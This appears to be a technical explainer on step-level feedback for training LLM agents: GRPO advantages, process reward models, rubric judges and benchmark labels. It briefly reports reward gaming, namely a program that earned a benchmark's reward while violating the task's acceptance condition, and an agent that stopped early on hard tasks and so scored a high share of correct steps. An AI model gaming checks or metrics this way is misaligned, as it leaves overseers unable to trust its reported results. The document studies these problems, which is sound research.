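# Step-level feedback for LLM agents: trained verifiers, per-query rubrics and reusable rubrics

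## How agents are trained and where feedback on steps comes in

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a search, calling a tool or editing a file. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often refine such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually the grade depends only on the final result, for example whether the answer matches a reference answer. Process supervision adds feedback on the steps that led to that result.

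### One question, two ways to the answer

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scoring the steps of search agents, gives this example question: "In what year was the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor founded?" The paper's agents can either search, which returns one passage of text, or finish, which submits an answer and ends the attempt.

Suppose the agent guesses 1755 and submits it immediately. On another attempt, it looks up the university where Tokarev taught, looks up that university's founding year, and then submits 1755. The second attempt takes three steps. A step is one turn of the agent (its message and its tool call) together with the result that the environment returns, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps. An outcome reward scores only the final result, so both trajectories earn a reward of 1 for ending in the correct year.

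The reward is accurate about the answers, since both are right. But a model that has learned to guess founding years will probably fail on the next university, while one that has learned to look them up has a decent chance.

### How GRPO turns a reward into an update

Much of the work on search agents builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Like its predecessors, it needs an advantage for each trajectory: a number for how much better the trajectory did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the policy (the agent, seen as the model in training) more likely to produce that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network. It samples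 several trajectories for the same query, a group, and compares their rewards with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$ and $G$ is the number of trajectories in the group. Take an invented group of four attempts at the Tokarev question:

| Trajectory | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
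|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guessed 1755 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Found the university, then its founding year | 1 | +1 |
| C | Guessed a wrong year | 0 | −1 |
| D | Found the university, then took the wrong date from a passage | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at exactly +1 and −1. (This holds if the standard deviation divides by the group size, as in the formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Dividing by one less than the group size gives about ±0.87, which changes nothing of substance.)

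GRPO with an outcome reward then assigns the trajectory's advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) that the model produced in it. The first search in D therefore gets −1, the same as the misread date that made D fail, even though that search may be identical to the first search in B. The guess in A gets the same +1 as the research in B.

In one respect the guess does even better. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each trajectory, which gives a short trajectory as much total weight as a long one. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, notes that each token of a long output then counts for less. If the guess runs to 20 tokens and the research to 200, each token of the guess carries ten times the weight. (*DAPO* changes the averaging so that every token counts equally.)

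The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts in a group get the same result, because the spread is small. With one success in sixteen attempts, the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If that success was a lucky guess, the guess still gets the strongest push in the group.

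### When every attempt earns the same reward

If all four attempts succeed, the mean reward is 1 and every deviation from it is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the advantage undefined and *DAPO* takes it as zero, but either way the query contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all four fail. Even if one attempt was a guess and another was careful research, the policy learns nothing from the difference.

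In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewards were identical within 41% to 48% of the groups sampled while training search agents. *DAPO* reports that the share of groups in which every answer is correct keeps rising during training, so a batch of fixed size holds fewer and fewer useful queries.

*DAPO* uses "dynamic sampling", which draws more queries than the batch needs and drops those on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, continuing until the batch is full. Added after several other changes to GRPO, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 42% to 50%. The gain may not carry over to agents. When Liu and colleagues trained search agents at three model sizes, DAPO's average accuracy differed from plain GRPO's by +0.5, −0.2 and −1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. They were testing a rival method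 of their own, but DAPO and GRPO were both baselines in that study.

Discarding groups also skews what the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the queries most likely to be lost are easy ones and hard ones, which rarely produce a success in a small group, so training drifts toward queries of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that discarding also distorts the updates on queries the policy seldom solves. Most failures on these queries are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage would have been zero. Once the filter removes those groups, all the remaining failures have negative advantages. The update therefore leans more toward avoiding wrong answers already seen and less toward reinforcing the rare right one.

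A developer can get a training signal from unanimous groups without looking at the steps by comparing each reward with a constant instead of the group mean. Four successes would then all get a positive advantage, but this would reinforce the guess along with the research. To tell the two apart, the developer needs information that the outcome does not contain.

### Good steps in failed runs

Mixed outcomes do not solve the problem either. The rewards for A, B, C and D vary widely, but training still penalizes the good search in D for a later mistake. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. With a single reward per trajectory, training can only do this by averaging across trajectories.

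The step labels in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show how often good and bad steps occur in the same trajectory. Human experts marked each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories from four existing benchmarks as correct, neutral or incorrect.

| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
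| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (tool calls over several turns) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

Nearly two thirds of the steps in the failed tool-calling runs were fine. If GRPO had trained on those runs with outcome rewards alone, in groups containing both successful and failed runs, it would have made all of these steps less likely. If anything, the labelling rule understates the share of fine steps, because it also counts steps that depend on an earlier error as incorrect until the agent corrects that error.

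Training on outcome rewards alone does work. A good first search will appear in successful trajectories more often than in failed ones, so over enough groups, training should make it more likely. Tian and colleagues started several methods from the same warmed-up model and scored them on HotpotQA by exact match with the reference answer. Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes alone, went from 35.4% to 39.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 28.0% to 34.6% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But averaging out the errors in credit takes many samples, and each sample is a full run with its own searches and tool calls. The longer the trajectory, the more steps share a single reward. Averaging also cannot correct a bad habit that tends to produce right answers, such as guessing a year that is easy to guess.

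### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers first compared grading steps with grading results in mathematics, where a step is a line of working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained DeepMind models on grade-school word problems. Without a learned reward model, final-answer supervision gave an error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from imitating human-written solutions. The methods differed more in trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contained at least one wrong step. This is the mathematical equivalent of the Tokarev guess. The best model trained only on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. The raters disagreed a good deal, and the 12.4% could range from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on how their disagreements are resolved.

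Uesato and colleagues also rewarded the policy with a model trained to predict final correctness, and trace error fell to 5.5%. That model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. So useful step feedback does not necessarily require anyone to label steps, though they warned that the effect might be specific to the dataset.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems and used far more labels, 800,000 from human labellers. They trained a step-level verifier, a model that scores individual steps, which the literature usually calls a process reward model (PRM). When they used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level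 verifier reached 72.9% and a verifier trained on outcomes reached 63.8%. The two had learned from different data, so they repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large verifier in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better there as well.

This is good evidence that step labels make better verifiers in mathematics, but it doesn't show how well training a policy on step scores works, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. *DeepSeekMath* did train a policy on step scores, using a variant of GRPO that rewards each reasoning step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader shift from human labels to automated ones, and from picking answers to reinforcement learning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) concluded that process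 rewards improve accuracy but can destabilise the reasoning. This is weak evidence, because it comes from single runs of a half-billion-parameter model and 45 test problems.

### What changes when the model acts

A reader can usually tell from the page whether a line of algebra is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the model can cross it out and continue from the line above, which only adds some text. An agent's steps are harder to judge and harder to undo, to varying degrees.

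An agent's actions can have side effects that it cannot undo. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, instead stress that a poor click on a website often does almost no harm, because the agent can press the back button. The same carelessness can waste one step in a browser but do lasting damage in a mailbox, so a step's quality depends on the environment as well as on the reasoning behind it.

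Exploration is also difficult to judge, because an agent often has to try something to find out whether it helps. A search for "Tokarev professor" might return a passage about some other Tokarev. The search was reasonable even though the result was useless, and a verifier that marks it as an error may teach the agent to search less. Fan and colleagues reserve their neutral label for such cases, including a valid web address that returns an error page. Lightman's labellers could also mark a step neutral, but they used the label for ambiguity, such as a line that was subtly misleading or technically valid but a poor idea. Xi and colleagues add a case where a useful step seems to take the agent further from its goal. To post a comment, an agent may first have to leave the page to log in, and a verifier that measured only how near the agent was to the comment box would penalize that step.

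In mathematics, a cheap way to label a step without human labour is to restart from it several times and count how often the solution comes out right. The result is called a Monte Carlo label. Restarting a written solution only requires copying some text, but restarting an agent requires restoring the state of the environment and running everything that follows. Labelling just the two searches in trajectory B with eight continuations each would take sixteen more runs, most of them with searches of their own. Liu and colleagues call this cost prohibitive for search agents. Restarting a search agent is at least possible, since a search does not normally alter what it searches. Once an agent has sent an email to a real customer, the earlier state cannot be restored, and the developer needs a simulated environment or a different kind of label.

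### Three routes, and a complaint about two of them

A developer can get feedback on steps by training a step-level verifier for agents, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics. Given the Tokarev trajectory so far, the verifier might return 0.8 for the first search, with no explanation.

The other routes use a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and a judge, which is a language model that applies the rubric or compares two trajectories. With a per-query rubric, a language model writes the criteria for one query. For this query, the criteria might include whether the agent identified Tokarev's university and whether it looked up the founding year of that institution and no other. A shared rubric is worded generally enough to grade many queries. Its criteria might include whether each search names the thing and the property the agent is looking for, or whether the agent had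 evidence for its answer before it stopped. The routes can also be combined, as when Tian and colleagues train a single model to write new criteria for each step and score the step against them.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a store of shared rubrics, argue that trained verifiers are expensive and that per-query rubrics are inconsistent across queries and discarded after one use. These criticisms motivate their own method and should be treated as claims to be tested. The claim about cost depends on what is being compared. Xi and colleagues also found the usual labels expensive, but they used a cheaper way to estimate them and still trained a verifier. A shared store also costs money, since Liu and colleagues call an outside language model to draft and merge rubrics and to compare trajectories.

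A stricter rubric for one query than for another does not make GRPO's comparisons unfair, because GRPO compares a trajectory only with others for the same query, and all of those are scored with the same rubric. Any harm from inconsistency would come over many updates. For example, if one rubric rewards a second confirming search and another penalises it as redundant, the policy gets contradictory training signals about the same habit. An experiment can measure whether this happens often enough to lower accuracy. Discarding rubrics after use wastes money only to the extent that their criteria would have been useful again, and a criterion about Tokarev's university would not have been.

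## Deciding what counts as a good step

A trained verifier, a per-query rubric and a reusable rubric all need a definition of a good step. The developer has to decide how much of the trajectory to grade at once, what to ask about it, and whether the grader can see what happened afterwards. These choices can change whether the same search is graded as good or bad.

### Token, turn or subgoal

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, orders the units that can receive credit by size, from single tokens through segments and turns to the whole attempt. The turn is a convenient unit for agents because the environment responds after each one, so a grader can compare the agent's action with the response.

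Training still updates individual tokens, so the training method has to divide a turn's credit among them. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does this as a separate step, after fixing how much credit the action deserves. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where an agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent's three turns get advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88, and a token-level adjustment then refines each one. In the command that picks up the book, "take" gains 0.18 and "from" loses 0.70. Scores for single tokens are hard to check against human judgement, because a person could argue about whether picking up the book was a good move but would struggle to say what was wrong with "from".

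A developer can also grade larger units, such as subgoals. The Tokarev question has two: identifying the university and finding its founding year. *HIPIF* (2026) penalises choosing a bad subgoal separately from bad work on a subgoal. An agent that sets out to find Tokarev's birthplace has chosen a bad subgoal, while the agent in trajectory D chose a good one but misread a date. *MileGPO* (2026) tries to infer the milestones from the trajectories themselves, because not every state on a successful run marks real progress. Grading by subgoal allows detours, since an agent that finds the university in three searches reaches the same milestone as one that finds it in a single search. However, the grade does not show which of the three searches were wasted.

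### Correct, helpful, or more likely to succeed

A grader can ask whether a step was correct, meaning that its claims are true and its actions are valid given what the agent knew. It can ask whether the step helped, meaning that it moved the task forward. Or it can ask how much the step changed the chance of success. If $p_t$ is the probability that the agent succeeds when it continues from the end of step $t$, the score of the step is

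$$\Delta_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

The table shows the answers to all three questions for the Tokarev trajectories. The starting chance is 0.5, because two of the four attempts succeeded, and the other probabilities are invented. Suppose the wrong date in D was 1940. *GRASP* (2026) prints a search agent's run on this question. The passage the agent found gives 1755 as the year Moscow State University was founded and 1940 as the year it took Lomonosov's name, so the mistake is easy to make.

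| Step | Correct? | Helped? | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits 1755 without searching | True but unsupported | Yes | 0.5 to 1 (+0.5) |
| B and D search for the university | Yes | Yes | 0.5 to 0.7 (+0.2) |
| B and D search for its founding year | Yes | Yes | 0.7 to 0.9 (+0.2) |
| B submits 1755 | Yes | Yes | 0.9 to 1 (+0.1) |
| D submits 1940 | No | No | 0.9 to 0 (−0.9) |
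| An agent repeats a search that already worked | Yes | No | 0.7 to 0.7 (0) |
| An agent mistakes a namesake at the same university for Tokarev | No | Yes | 0.5 to 0.7 (+0.2) |

Scoring steps by the change in the chance of success works well for D, because it credits the good searches and penalizes the misread date. It does not penalize the guess in A. The changes along a trajectory always add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so every successful run totals +0.5, and A gets the same credit in one step that B gets over three. A grader that checks correctness, and counts an unsupported answer as incorrect, would penalize the guess but not the repeated search.

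The chance of success also depends on which model continues from the step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels learns how likely the model that wrote the continuations is to reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If that model has memorized the founding years of famous universities, looking one up barely changes its chances. A right answer can also follow from a step that isn't correct, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes and the namesake in the table shows.

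Zhang defines a step's contribution as the expected difference in reward between the action taken and some alternative, when both start from the same restored state and follow the same rules afterward. The contribution's size therefore depends on the alternative. For example, searching for a founding year is much better than guessing it, but no better than the same search in slightly different words. Zhang also proves that when the environment has hidden state, a log of text, actions and rewards is sometimes not enough to determine even whether a contribution is positive or negative. A judge's answer of "yes, this helped" after reading a trajectory is an informed opinion about what would otherwise have happened, not a measurement.

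Many schemes mix the questions. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) has a judge rate validity and progress separately, and counts a step as positive only if it is at least roughly valid and makes substantial progress. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sorts the steps of correct solutions into useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. Only useful steps earn a reward, so a routine step earns none even when it is correct. For agents, AgentPRM uses what *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls "promise-and-progress signals".

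### What the grader may see

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, varied both the question they gave the grader and how much of the trajectory they showed it. The grader was JEV, a closed model that answers a yes/no question with a score between 0 and 1. They asked it either whether the task would succeed after an action or whether the action had helped, and showed it either the trajectory up to that action or the whole trajectory. JEV scored every action of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen agent during training, and they added the scores to GRPO's advantages. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

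| Question to the grader | Grader sees | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will the task succeed? | Up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Did the action help? | Up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole trajectory | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did the action help? | Whole trajectory | 82.9% | 71.4% |

On ALFWorld, the best and worst agents were both trained with a grader that saw the whole trajectory. Once the grader can see the ending, "will the task succeed?" has the same answer at every step, so the scores mostly repeat the outcome reward. On 462 recorded trajectories, JEV's average answer to that question was 0.63 for actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. When the question was whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

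The comparison among the four kinds of grading is more reliable than the comparison with outcome rewards, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the outcome-only figures from an earlier paper. They also used their three random seeds only to vary the evaluation, not the training, so small differences, such as 79.0% against 78.3%, mean little.

In one trajectory scored by JEV, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. When JEV saw only what came before each action, it gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug away and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole trajectory, the score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The score for putting the cold mug away fell only to 0.60, which was still above the 0.50 for walking to the microwave. In this example, hindsight helped JEV more in identifying the useful steps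 than in identifying the mistake.

A grader that knows the outcome may also unfairly mark down a sensible search that failed through bad luck. Fan and colleagues try to prevent this in AgentProcessBench by giving the grader the complete trajectory with an instruction to judge each step only on the information available at that point.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests graders without showing them what happens after a step. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history so far, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, and the grader has to pick the correct one. A verifier is in the same position when it has to choose an action before the agent takes it. Many open-source language models, and verifiers built for mathematics or web browsing, struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when random guessing would get 50%.

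A grader needs access to an agent's steps to grade them, whatever its instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared agent runs with altered copies, many of which ended in the same reply as the original. A judge given every step and told to check each one distinguished all of these same-reply copies from their originals. A judge given only the reply received the same prompt for both, so it had no basis for telling them apart.

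### The labels in AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench puts correctness and helpfulness on a single scale. The unit is one message from the agent, including any tool call.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | A suitable tool call; a correct reading of a result; catching and fixing an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little effect | A valid web address that returns an error; a restatement of what the agent already knew |
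| −1 | Wrong or harmful | A misread result; invented evidence; a breach of policy; repeating a failed action unchanged |

Trajectory B would get +1 three times, and D would get +1, +1 and −1. The unlucky search for "Tokarev professor" would get 0. The guess in A is harder to label. It is true and completes the task, but the prompt defines +1 as correct given the information available at the time, and the agent had none. The guess is not quite invented evidence either, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about it.

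The neutral label, 0, is for exploratory steps that taught the agent something but achieved nothing, since neither "right" nor "wrong" suits them. Under the prompt's instructions, the label typically drops from 0 to −1 if the agent keeps repeating a failed action without a meaningful change. Annotators gave the neutral label to only 2.6% to 10.2% of steps, depending on the benchmark and on whether the run succeeded.

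The neutral label is also hard to reconcile with the instruction to avoid hindsight. Fan and colleagues observe that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or doesn't use what it retrieved. A grader that strictly follows the instruction has to ignore this later evidence, which would separate 0 from +1.

### Carrying an error forward

An agent searching for Tokarev's university could settle on the wrong one, since the search in *GRASP* also returned a passage about Siberian State Technological University. If it then looks up that university's founding year, reads the passage correctly and submits the date, each of these later steps contains no mistake when judged on its own.

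Fan and colleagues use an error-propagation rule: they label every step that depends on a mistake −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that does not depend on it. For example, if an agent notices that it has identified the wrong university and searches again, that step earns +1. The rule gives annotators a consistent way to label careful work based on a false premise. *ProcessBench*, a similar test for mathematics, records only where the first error occurs. When *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) used that test to grade individual steps, it had to count every step after the first error as wrong, and it acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning really proceeds.

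The first error in a run is not always the one that made it fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes an agent that wastes some of its budget early and later misunderstands something. The waste caused the failure only if the lost budget stopped the agent from avoiding the later mistake. A grader that finds the first step scored −1 has found the earliest error, which may not be the one the developer most needs to fix.

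### How reliable the human labels are

The benchmark has 200 tasks, 50 from each of the four sources in the earlier table. Five agents (two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) attempted each task, producing the 1,000 trajectories. The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year of experience with language models, and had to pass a test first. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

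Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.767. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 53% of steps, mainly because +1 is so common.

Pilot studies had shown that people found GAIA and τ²-Bench hard to label consistently, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators the official solutions, along with labels suggested by three language models. People who rely on the same suggestions tend to agree even where the suggestions are wrong. But the final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not just copy them. As a check, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without any suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

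Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much bias. This is plausible, but the check cannot clearly separate the two explanations, because harder work and less anchoring would both lower agreement. It would help to know how often two unaided annotators agree. The same question applies to other datasets, such as the one in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted its annotations and two people reviewed them, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94.

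### How well models reproduce the labels

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the same grading prompt and measured two things. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the model's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model puts the first −1 at the same step as the humans did, or agrees with them that there is no −1. A selection of the results:

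| Grader | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Even the best grader put the first error in the wrong place, or was wrong about whether there was one, in about a third of trajectories. First-error accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories, depending on the model.

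The step accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a grader that marked every step +1 would score roughly 63%, going by the published shares of each label. Eight of the eleven Qwen and Llama models did worse than that. Fan and colleagues broke down mistakes by label for two graders, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model. Both used +1 too often and were least accurate on neutral steps, which they tended to mark +1. Training an agent on rewards from graders like these would reinforce a fair number of steps that deserve no credit.

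These models date from around the beginning of 2026, and none are from the GPT-6 generation, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues already used in their study. Current models may therefore score higher.

The few newer results on AgentProcessBench are for small models. Fan, Cong and colleagues, some of whom also built the benchmark, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a whole trajectory succeeded and found that the models also became better at locating the first error. Average first-error accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for a 4-billion-parameter thinking model and from 41.5% to 46.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the original benchmark paper had already reported 46.0% for what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter model without this training, so the second gain is no bigger than the difference between the two papers' evaluations.

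The gains were smaller than in mathematics. Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail without taking any clearly invalid step, for example by not gathering enough evidence.

### When counting good steps misleads

Comparing agents by their share of good steps can favour those that give up early. Of the five agents in AgentProcessBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more errors. In a hypothetical case, two agents both find Tokarev's university but fail the task. One then submits a wrong guess, so one of its two steps is good. The other confuses the university with a different one and spends six more steps researching the wrong place. Only one of its eight steps is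 good, because the error carries forward.

Counting steps is also an unreliable way to choose between attempts. Fan and colleagues had several graders choose one of eight attempts at each question in a set from GAIA. The grader could pick the first attempt it predicted would succeed, the one with the most +1 steps, or the one with the highest share of +1 steps. A two-stage method kept the attempts predicted to succeed, then used the step labels to choose among them.

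| Grader | Predicted outcome | Outcome, then steps | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

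For the two Qwen graders, picking the attempt with the most +1 steps or the highest share of +1 steps worked better than picking by predicted outcome. For the other three, picking by the number of +1 steps did 6 to 10 points worse than picking by predicted outcome. Counting +1 steps favours long attempts, which fail more often on GAIA questions. Using the share of +1 steps reduces this bias, but it still did slightly worse than the predicted outcome for these three graders.

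The two-stage method beat the predicted-outcome method with all five graders. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since the outcome method takes the first attempt that looks successful without comparing it with the rest. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no grader, reached 49.1%. The two-stage method beat that with only three of the five graders. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of the questions.

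Fan and colleagues then repeated the two-stage selection without the error-propagation rule, so graders judged each step independently. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader, but fell by 13.2 points with its thinking version and by 5.7 with Gemini. They suggest that the rule helps when a grader reliably recognises a chain of errors. With a poor grader, one step wrongly marked as an error could remove the credit for the rest of a good attempt.

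The benchmark's scores give this explanation little support. On GAIA, the two versions of DeepSeek had almost the same step accuracy (61.8% without thinking and 60.2% with it) and first-error accuracy (48.0% and 49.2%), yet dropping the rule moved their results in opposite directions. The test was also small, since all the published percentages fit a set of 53 questions. The three changes would then be two, seven and three questions, and chance could easily account for the smaller ones.

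## Training a step-level verifier

The graders in AgentProcessBench were general-purpose language models following a prompt. A developer can instead train a step-level verifier, which requires many labelled steps. Training methods differ mainly in where those labels come from.

### Human labels

Annotators read a recorded trajectory and label each step. They need only the record, so this works even for actions that cannot be repeated, such as sending an email to a customer. The best-known set of such labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected for solutions to math problems.

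Human labels are noisy because annotators disagree. The AgentProcessBench annotators initially differed on about one step in nine. The labels also cover only the kinds of steps that existed at the time of annotation, so if the agent later starts taking new kinds of steps, someone has to label new trajectories.

### Monte Carlo continuations

Suppose a developer wants to label the second search in trajectory B, the one for the university's founding year. They restore the state just after that search and let the agent finish the task eight times. If six of the eight runs submit the right year, the label is 6/8 = 0.75. Its standard error is

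$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

and a 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.93. A step with only an even chance of success would produce six or more successes about one time in seven. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 continuations for this one step.

The estimated change in the chance of success is even noisier, because it is the difference between two estimates. If the state before the search also gets eight continuations and four succeed, the search appears to raise the chance of success by 0.25, with a standard error of 0.23.

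Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for mathematics, replaced human annotators with continuations. Xi and colleagues compare against a version that samples 16 continuations per step and gives the step a 1 if any succeeds and a 0 if none does. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves the agent with a 10% chance of success still gets a 1 about four times out of five.

More sampling doesn't remove the label's dependence on the model that writes the continuations, or the need for an environment that allows restarts.

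### Verdicts from a stronger model

A larger language model can read each trajectory and label its steps, and the verifier learns to reproduce those labels. Like human annotation, this needs only the recorded trajectory. Unlike sampling noise, however, errors in the larger model's labels are systematic. For example, the best grader on AgentProcessBench gives +1 too often, and a verifier would learn the same bias however many of that grader's verdicts it was trained on.

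Fan, Cong and colleagues list scores on the mathematics test ProcessBench for verifiers trained on different kinds of labels. Its F1 score balances how often a verifier finds the first error in a flawed solution against how often it accepts a correct one.

| Verifier | Source of labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 28.9 |
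| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | Monte Carlo, with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Stronger model | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | None | 63.8 |

The PRM800K and Math-Shepherd verifiers start from the same base model, but the PRM800K verifier, which was trained on human labels, scores almost twice as high. The other rows differ in model size and data as well as labels, so they give only a rough ranking. Qwen3-4B-Instruct did slightly worse after training on Monte Carlo labels than it did with prompting alone, partly because the prompted model reasons before it answers, while the trained one gives a score immediately.

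### Exact checks

In some domains a program can check a step outright. For *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the model first learns to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a parser can extract individual claims. The program compares each claim with the rules of the domain, the output of an engine or a consistency check, and gives it a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward for the reasoning is a weighted average:

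$$R = \sum_{k} w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

No language model acts as a judge during training, and each check takes little compute and is often a comparison of two numbers. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses a formal prover, a program that checks logical derivations, to pass or fail each step. So far this approach covers only first-order logic.

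These labels have almost no random noise, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks a step checked by execution well above one scored by a learned model. But they leave out whatever a program can't check. For the Tokarev question, a program could check that the submitted year appears in a passage the agent has read. That check would catch the guess in A, where the agent read nothing, but it would miss the error in D, because 1940 is in the passage too. It also wouldn't show whether a search was worth making.

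The checker's criteria can also differ from the task's. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that earned a benchmark's reward while violating the acceptance condition stated in the task. A policy trained against that checker would receive full reward each time it committed the same violation.

### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Two papers from 2025 each call their system AgentPRM, and the methods are different. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, gets Monte Carlo targets without restoring any state. The policy runs many complete trajectories, several per task, and a lookup table records which of them took the same action in the same state. The target for a step is the average result of the trajectories that passed through it:

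$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} \; \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

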